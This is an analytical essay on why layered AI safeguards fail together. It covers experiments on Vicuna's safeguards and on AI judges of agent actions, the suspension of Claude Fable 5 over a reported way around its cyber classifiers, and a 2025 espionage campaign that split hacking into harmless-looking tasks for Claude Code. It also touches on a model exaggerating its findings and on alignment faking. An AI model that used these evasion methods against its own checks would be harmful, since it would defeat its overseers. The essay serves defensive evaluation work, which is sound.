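Software engineers ran into correlated failure decades before AI safeguards existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method stayed rare because it was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that AI models write programs cheaply.

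The method works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a small missile-defence program without discussing it with one another, then ran all the programs on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. At these rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

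Some students made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. A shared education doesn't explain this, because every common fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared at both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

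Difficulty can cause correlated failure even when the layers have no flaw in common, as Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically in 1985. Suppose that 20 of every 100 harmful requests are hard to recognise, and that two layers share no code, training data or design error. Each layer catches all the easy requests and misses half of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each then misses 10 requests in 100, and both miss a quarter of the 20 hard ones. The joint miss rate is therefore 5%, which is no better than that of the correlated pair in the first example.

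Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the assumption of independence was "not tenable". They also found clear evidence that different versions give some improvement over a single one. But nobody can say how much without measuring the dependence, which is hard for a system that rarely fails. Ideally, an engineer would choose versions so that each handles well the inputs on which the other tends to fail. Aircraft designers attempt something similar by installing instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles.

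### Seven safeguards around a small model

Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026) reports an experiment with seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open model from 2023. They chose a weakly protected model because correlated failure is impossible to measure if the safeguards hardly ever fail.

One safeguard was a guard model, a separate classifier that judged both requests and replies. Two linear probes read Vicuna's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. Two filters looked for unusual text. The remaining two safeguards changed how Vicuna answered. One added an instruction that encouraged refusals, and the other ran several slightly altered copies of each request and took a majority vote.

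The attacker was an automated search that kept rewording 100 harmful requests and had information about which safeguard was in place. Without any safeguard, it succeeded in 74% of attempts.

The study separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

1. Can an attacker reach the same harms past each layer, if free to write a new prompt for each?
2. Do two layers miss the same prompt?
3. How much gets past the whole stack when an attacker works against all of it at once?

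To answer the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of the 100 harms the search obtained. Among the safeguards other than the guard model, pairwise correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Taken alone, these correlations would be evidence that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

But the researchers had also run the same attack several times against Vicuna with no safeguard, and the average correlation between those runs was 0.62. The most correlated pair of safeguards exceeded this average by only 0.026, much less than the 0.094 by which the correlations between unprotected runs differed. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that between two unprotected runs.

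Much of the safeguards' apparent agreement came from the requests, because Vicuna produces some kinds of harmful answer more readily than others. When the researchers adjusted for how easily the unprotected model produced each kind, 71% of the average correlation disappeared, though this doesn't show that the safeguards were independent.

To answer the second question, they showed 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. Correlations computed from the results would mostly reflect which safeguards blocked nothing. The early probe and one of the filters, for example, had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked a single prompt. The other filter blocked 7, the middle probe 30, and the guard model 786.

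The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the versions that the search had reworded to get past it, so an ordinary test can be very misleading. Anthropic's probe is of the same broad type, but its developers trained it on different data for a much stronger model, so this result doesn't measure how well Anthropic's probe works.

### The whole stack did worse than its parts suggested

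A company that has tested each layer separately might estimate the strength of the stack by counting the harms that got past every layer in those tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of directly attacking the assembled stack.

With all seven safeguards in place, the attack succeeded 2% of the time. The guard model alone had let through 3%, so the other six added too little to measure. The researchers then removed the guard model. Based on the separate tests, 47% of attempts should have got past the remaining six layers, but 57% did. The best of the six had let through 65% on its own. Stacking all six therefore blocked about 7 percentage points more, less than half the roughly 17 that the company in this example would have expected.

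The harm to ordinary users was also larger than predicted. When the researchers tested each safeguard separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. It also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests.

These extra refusals came from interactions between the safeguards. The added instruction and the vote both change how Vicuna responds, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The probes then read activations that the other safeguards have already altered. The formula for joint misses assumes that both layers receive the same input, so it doesn't cover these effects.

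Interactions can also disable a defence outright. *The Price of Safety* (2026) studied defences for the stored memory of AI agents. When the researchers wrapped four of these defences around one another, one component lost access to the memory and failed on every question. They noticed because the system crashed, and they fixed the problem before the reported tests. If the component had failed silently, the results could have looked valid.

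### The best layer against one attack was weak against another

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with a different attacker, an AI model that used Vicuna's replies to rewrite its requests. This attacker made about a thirtieth as many tries, which probably explains its lower success rate against the unprotected model.

| Safeguard tested alone | Success of the first attack | Success of the second attack |
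|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Instruction that encourages refusals | 75% | 7% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Filter for unlikely wording | 72% | 24% |
| Filter for odd tokens | 74% | 24% |

The guard model had stopped nearly every attempt in the first experiment, but it made little difference against the second attacker, whose attempts succeeded 19% of the time with the guard model and 22% with no safeguard. The instruction that encouraged refusals had not helped against the first attack, but it cut the second attack's success rate by about two thirds.

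A company that had run only the first test might have kept the guard model and dropped the instruction. The table gives a better reason than the multiplication for using several layers: the company doesn't know which attack will come next. The correlation between two safeguards may also change with the attacker, so any single figure for it could mislead.

### Rules and judges for an agent's actions

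The second experiment concerned AI agents, which can delete files or publish passwords as well as write text. In October 2026, Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tested five layers that check an agent's proposed action before it happens. One layer used 174 rules to search the text of the action for known dangerous patterns. The other four were AI judges, general-purpose chat models that read the action and give a verdict. Three were Claude models and the fourth was GPT-5.5.

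Yang ran all five layers on 1,119 actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. The rules missed 13.4% of these and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If the two failed independently, about 1.4% would get past both. The actual figure was 1.3%, or 7 actions.

A pair of judges did much worse. Each missed 10.5% of the actions, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%. Instead, both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.43, the value in the worked example.

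Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. The formula is

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, that is the square root of *p*₁ × *p*₂. In the worked example *g* is 0.1, so *n* = ln(0.049) / ln(0.1), or about 1.3. The company runs two layers and gets the protection of 1.3. In Yang's data the two judges also come to 1.3, while the rules and the judge come to 2.1, about what two independent layers would give.

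The measure can mislead when the layers have very different miss rates. If one layer misses 50% and the other 5%, *n* comes to 1.6 even when every miss of the better layer is also a miss of the worse one. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible *n* beside each result. This minimum was close to 1 for most of the main comparisons.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as theirs overlapped with each other. The difference between rules and judges probably matters more because a pattern search and a language model fail for different reasons. A rule fails when nobody anticipated a command's wording. A judge handles unfamiliar wording well enough but can misjudge whether the action is dangerous, and another judge may make the same mistake.

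The overall pattern held across model versions, but individual miss rates changed. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the dangerous actions in one round, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a repeat. Yang also found that requests for one model had sometimes gone to another. An older version answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in the log. A company that measures its layers once and doesn't record which model answers each call could be relying on a combination it has never tested.

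### What a layer adds to the others

Yang tested the obvious rule for choosing a new layer, which is to pick the one with the lowest miss rate. The test took the dangerous actions that three judges missed and counted how many a further layer would block. The last column of the table adds up the results for all four ways of choosing three judges out of four. Only an outright block counts as a catch here.

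| Layer added to three judges | Miss rate on its own | Missed actions it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules plus a package for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge (average) | 13.3% | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge had almost the same miss rate, but the rules caught about four times as many of the actions the other judges missed.

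The cloud package cut the miss rate of the rules by a fifth, but the full stack caught no additional actions because the three judges already caught everything the package added. A developer who tested only the rule layer would have reported good progress. The list of 50 patterns looked useless on its own but still improved the stack a little.

Software testing has a similar result. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, showed that the value of combining several fault-finding methods depends both on how good each one is and on how far they depend on one another.

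To be useful, an extra layer has to make different mistakes from the other layers, but it also has to be competent at the task. In one of Yang's three collections of actions, which covered cloud services and other areas the standard rules weren't designed for, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. Even if those misses were independent of a judge's, the rules would let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed.

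### When a judge passes the case to a person

The layers could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or refer it to a human. Whether a referral counts as a catch depends on what the human then does, but Yang's experiment had no human reviewers. The study therefore reports every result twice, counting referrals once as catches and once as misses.

How referrals were counted mattered most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other layers each referred between 2 and 17. When referrals counted as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions and was by far the most accurate judge. Its miss rate rose to 9.8% when they counted as misses, similar to the other layers' rates.

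According to Yang, the choice of whether to count referrals as catches reversed five conclusions, though some changed only in degree. The first was this ranking of the judges. Second, GPT-5.5 seemed to share fewer misses with the other judges when referrals counted. Third, the apparent benefit of using a judge from another company halved when referrals did not count. Fourth, adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge produced 21 more catches with referrals and 13 without. In all four cases, counting referrals made the judge that referred most look better than its own decisions justified. Fifth, on one collection of actions, a rule layer with a judge significantly outperformed two judges in 6 of 12 comparisons when referrals counted and in all 12 when they did not.

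The results for whole stacks also depend on whether referrals count as catches. All four judges together missed 5 dangerous actions if referrals counted and 19 if they did not. By the stricter count, the rules combined with any single judge missed between 7 and 14, fewer than all four judges together.

GPT-5.5's 1.4% miss rate counts every referral as a success, which assumes that human reviewers stop every dangerous action they receive. A company would need to know how often its own reviewers do so. If they wrongly approve half of the 8.4% that GPT-5.5 referred, the miss rate is 1.4% plus 4.2%, or 5.6%. If they approve everything, as a rushed reviewer with too many alerts might, the rate is 9.8% and the review adds no protection.

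### Hard cases or shared weaknesses

Neither experiment can fully explain why layers fail together. Some cases may be hard to judge, like the hard requests in the earlier example, or the layers may share a weakness, such as one caused by training on similar text. If a company has two overlapping judges that share a weakness, replacing one with a different kind of layer should help. If the problem is that some actions are hard to recognise, a different layer may struggle with them too, and the company might do better to collect more information about each action or limit what the agent can do.

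Yang's estimates of how much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers the study used to decide that a case was hard and on how it counted referrals. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the share was 71% for Vicuna but 34% for a second model, Llama 2. They had expected the safeguards to share weaknesses because all seven protected the same model, but their data could neither confirm nor rule this out. An experiment that kept the safeguards the same and changed only the model they protect could test this.

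Another approach is to reason about shared weaknesses in advance. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail. The paper focuses on misaligned models, but some of the techniques also train models to refuse harmful requests.

Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that human feedback could fail under five of the seven conditions, including when a model only pretends to be aligned during training. The other two could fail under the same five, and also if AI systems colluded with one another. Using all three would therefore give a developer much less protection than if they failed independently. Two other techniques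 complement each other better: having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and directly adjusting a model's internal representations. Dangerous generalisation from training is the only condition that clearly threatens both.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on argument rather than measurement. Counting shared conditions also doesn't show how strongly failures are correlated, because some conditions may be far more likely than others. The analysis is most useful for deciding which combinations to test.

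### How far the results apply

Alotaibi and Ahmed's main results come from a model that was about three years old, with 7 billion parameters and weak protections. Their attacks used single prompts rather than long conversations. When they tried the same seven safeguards on Llama 2, which is equally old but refuses more readily, none of 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded, which left almost nothing to correlate. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks got past the stack, so it again did worse than predicted from testing the safeguards separately, which in this case was 1.3%.

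The same difficulty would arise with the best current safeguards. Anthropic's testers found only one high-risk weakness in its combined probe and classifier, and nobody can estimate a correlation from a single failure. So far, researchers can measure correlated failure well only in weak systems.

Yang's results have almost the opposite limitation, because the judges were recent models but no attacker adapted to them. Someone who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matched none of them, and the near-independence of rules and judges might then offer very little protection. The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections, because their developers had used those actions to tune or extend them. The rules missed about 6% there, compared with 53% on the third.

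The most encouraging result also rests on only 7 joint misses, so the true rate at which the rules and the judge both miss could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.5% and 2.6%. Yang's formal tests did not establish that the rules and judges were independent. On another research team's set of dangerous code, every layer missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

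Alotaibi and Ahmed's second attack shows how an adversary can undo a result that looked secure. They cite another example from McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who defeated a research pipeline of safeguards one stage at a time.

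## Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards and its suspension in June 2026

The strongest current safeguards fail too rarely for researchers to measure how their failures overlap, so the evidence about them comes mostly from tests before release and incidents afterwards. Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented case of both. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic switched the model off worldwide in response to a US government order.

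### One model in two forms

Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it. The first partners were members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in important software.

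Anthropic split the release because of the model's skill at hacking. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. The *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test in which a model had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable public model, succeeded in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller when the models only had to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description, with Mythos 5 at 83.8% and Opus 4.8 at 78.1%. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cyber request, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, so a blocked attacker gets a response from a model that is much worse at writing exploits.

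The classifiers consist of a probe followed by a language model, the same two-stage design that Anthropic uses against biological weapons. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form. On one set of exploit-writing tasks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after 27 turns on average, so the model had usually done some work before they blocked it.

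After the suspension, Anthropic published the four categories into which the classifiers sort cyber requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can't find | Block for ordinary users |
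| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many, block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, writing secure code, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Finding vulnerabilities appears in two rows because Anthropic's rule depends on what other models can do. If widely available models can find a flaw, the company thinks defenders should be able to find it with Fable 5 too. Anthropic aims to block the search if only Fable 5 could succeed. A classifier will struggle to apply this rule because people don't know how hard a vulnerability is to find until they have found it.

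Authorisation is just as hard to judge from text, so until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking, it blocks even testers whom companies pay to break into their own systems.

The other layers are safety training, access controls and offline monitoring for patterns of misuse after the fact. To support the monitoring, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that a tool released in public beta in November helps customers whose data Anthropic doesn't retain look for such patterns while keeping their conversations in their own cloud.

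Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but security researchers complained of many more. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who found that Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, although Anthropic's table classes that request as benign.

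### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic wrote a set of realistic hacking tasks and chose ones that older Claude models could usually complete. So if a tester couldn't get Fable 5 to do one, the likely reason was the safeguards, not the model's lack of skill.

Anthropic used these tasks in a bug bounty that it ran with the security company Gray Swan. Participants in the public competition attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards to Fable 5, though the probes differ between models. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two attacks succeeded, each on a single task from the simpler, more dual-use part of the set. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

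Anthropic also acknowledges that participants couldn't run highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The count of zero is not conclusive either, because if people with the same skills found three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours on average, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours.

Anthropic's automated attacker had advantages that people in the bounty lacked. It was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training, and it could spend up to 400 turns on a task and rewind whenever the classifiers blocked it. SC Media reports that it completed 5.4% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 56.6% with Opus 4.8 under its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5.4% a significant weakness because most of the tasks were simple. Still, an attacker more capable than Opus 4.7 might complete more tasks.

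Within a few hours, UK AISI's red team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the same approach sometimes took the model through several steps of an attack, but the testers couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model. Another outside partner had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. UK AISI probably got further because its experts developed their own attack.

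The testing company Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an existing attack on an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. Using the adapted attack, the testers got Opus 4.8, running behind almost the same safeguards as Fable 5, to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. They found no universal jailbreak.

These results roughly match Anthropic's expectation that its classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. Because Anthropic didn't expect the classifiers to be unbreakable, the launch also depended on monitoring and quick repairs.

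### A safeguard that users could not see

The first public dispute about Fable 5 was over another safeguard, meant to stop other companies from using the model to speed up their frontier AI development. In the original system card, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of such cases it would alter requests and steer the model's answers without telling the user. After protests, it changed the safeguard within 48 hours. Requests that trigger it now go to an Opus model, and the user can see the switch. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to withhold this kind of help but calls the original plan a serious mistake.

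Hiding the fallback makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose the classifier mistakes a student's project for the work of a rival laboratory. A student who can see the fallback knows that a weaker model answered and can rephrase the request or complain. Otherwise, the student may build on an answer that the company has deliberately made worse. Anthropic would also learn less about its errors, because users can't report false alarms they don't notice.

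A visible block gives attackers useful feedback. Someone who tries 20 wordings of a forbidden request learns at once which ones got through and can develop those further. If the system silently altered its answers, the attacker would have to check all 20 for hidden faults. Anthropic therefore tells its automated attacker about each block. For the same reason, the bounty was an easier test for the safeguards when participants couldn't rewind.

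Secrecy adds more protection when attackers can't easily check the answers they get. A hacker would soon notice a sabotaged exploit because it wouldn't work, but bad advice about training a large AI model might come to light only after weeks of expensive computing. The hidden safeguard was therefore probably most useful for requests about AI development, where Anthropic first planned to use it, and giving it up for the sake of honest users meant losing real protection. For cyber requests, Anthropic had planned from the start to tell users about every fallback.

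### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials in the Trump administration about a report by its own researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an exploit. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

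It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Accounts of what happened that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic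 refused to fix anything.

At about 5:30 p.m. the government sent a letter that placed both models under export controls. Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note on the order, advises other AI developers to consider whether they need controls to verify users' nationality.

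Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour it described. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure does not estimate how well the safeguards would stop new techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

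On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter dated 30 June (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's specialists thought highly of the same safeguards that had prompted the department to restrict the model.

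### A borderline answer or a failed safeguard

Anthropic argues that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique got past the classifiers only in their safety margin, where they block work that is probably harmless.

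Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, agreed after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote in a post quoted by Ma (2026) in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*. She described the prompts as the kind that defenders need to use. The earlier tests give this view some support, since Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits but only slightly better at reproducing known vulnerabilities.

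Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a very different account from administration officials, who say the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic had told the public that Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities out of general use, so by the officials' account, the central promise of the launch had failed within days. The government had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI security. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

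The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the technique unlocked. The company named the models that could do the same work, while officials gave no example of an advanced capability. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique abilities, but its evidence for this is the comparison with those models, which covers only the results in Amazon's report. To show that the technique was harmless, someone would also have to try it on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find.

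Other concerns may have influenced the government. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it. SiliconANGLE (2026) linked the order to a partial jailbreak by UK AISI, whose red team head had described it publicly on launch day. Judging by the published descriptions, that jailbreak was more serious than Amazon's because it elicited several steps of malicious activity. Most reports still name Amazon's findings as the trigger.

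Even if officials were right to want a halt, export controls were a poor tool for it. They sort users by nationality, which poorly predicts who will misuse a model. They also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing, who already had the model without Fable 5's classifiers and so gained nothing from a way around them. Ninety minutes is long enough to remove a model but, judging by Anthropic's earlier repairs, not to train, check and deploy a new classifier.

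The officials were in effect human reviewers of a flagged case. They had great authority but had given themselves less than a day, and they disagreed with the company about basic facts that joint testing could have settled. The two sides did this testing over the following two weeks, when the model was already offline.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Ma's article that the episode might make AI laboratories less willing to discuss weaknesses with the government. That would slow the repairs that imperfect classifiers need. Anthropic, however, promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. An administration official told Axios that future models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

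### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. After the relaunch, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each step up should mean a jailbreak several times more serious. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

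- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy the jailbreak is. Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, or if the developer cannot quickly fix the weakness.

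Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. The same output from a jailbroken model today would give an attacker zero capability gain, because the vulnerability is public and every scanner detects it.

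By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would also be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's account of it is right. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, but outsiders have reason to examine the scale, since it would give a zero to its main author's most damaging incident.

A jailbreak's score depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic includes other widely available AI models, and how much those help an attacker depends on their own safeguards. In July, FAR.AI broke one leading model's safeguards for $58. Once a model that poorly protected matches Fable 5's hacking skills, even a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could score zero. That would be a fair measure of what the attacker gains, but each developer could then cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to fix its own.

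A technique's discoverability score can change overnight, because it is zero while a trusted tester keeps the technique confidential and rises to the maximum once somebody posts it online. Assessors also have to guess how much effort a real attacker would need.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to set its own response, and the draft doesn't give these decisions to an independent body. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity. No level would require a government to act or to hold back. If the scale had existed in June, Anthropic could have argued for CJS-0 and the officials for CJS-4, but it would have been clear that they disagreed about capability gain, which they could have tested.

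In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard score for software vulnerabilities. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like Anthropic's draft. An industry body is less partial than a single developer, but its members make the products whose weaknesses the system would grade.

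### Looser rules for Fable 5.1

Anthropic applied a looser rule on vulnerabilities to Claude Opus 5 and then, in September, to Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, anyone may use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which software runs, because attackers often lack the source code. This rule is easier for a classifier to apply than a rule based on how hard a vulnerability is to find. Since Amazon's report was mainly about finding vulnerabilities, some of what alarmed officials in June may have been permitted by September.

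Fable 5.1 also blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though more than the less capable Claude Opus 5. It resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. Anthropic now describes jailbreaks using the four axes of its scale and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for either model.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, they produced a working exploit by combining its answers to harmless-looking requests with the work of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as much on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added no capability. But Anthropic's policy allowed the individual requests, and the classifiers blocked only those that stated the goal.

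## Finding misuse spread across many requests

To find misuse spread across many requests, a provider has to look at what an account does over days or weeks. Trajectory Labs' testers combined permitted answers into a working exploit, and a more accurate classifier for single exchanges would not have stopped them.

Requests that are harmless on their own can be harmful in sequence. Listing the services on a network, testing some passwords and exporting a database are all ordinary jobs, but in that order they may be steps in a data theft. In other cases the harm depends on who is asking, which the text of a request doesn't reveal. A hacking group exploited both problems in September 2025.

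### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

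The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After a person chose the target, the framework divided the break-in into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude, which mapped the network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators also told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security company with a defensive test.

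Claude's safety training stops cruder attempts. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, describes asking Claude Code for a hacking program and getting a blunt refusal. But each job in this campaign looked legitimate on its own, so neither the training nor the checks on single exchanges stopped the operation early. Both layers had the same weakness because they depended on context that the operators had withheld.

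Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers made perhaps four to six important decisions per target, such as whether to move from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the exploit. The attackers needed this review because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the operation would have needed about ten people without Claude. People built the framework, which was the hardest part.

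Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than any person could type. Klein added that the group worked from about nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Those habits helped Anthropic identify the group, and they show up only in a long record of activity.

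Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation. They banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning an account immediately limits the damage, but it probably also alerts the attackers before investigators know what else the group controls. The team used Claude extensively to analyse the data. The attackers had deceived the same model, but they had given it one small job at a time, while the investigators could give it the record of the whole operation. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

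### What outsiders could not check

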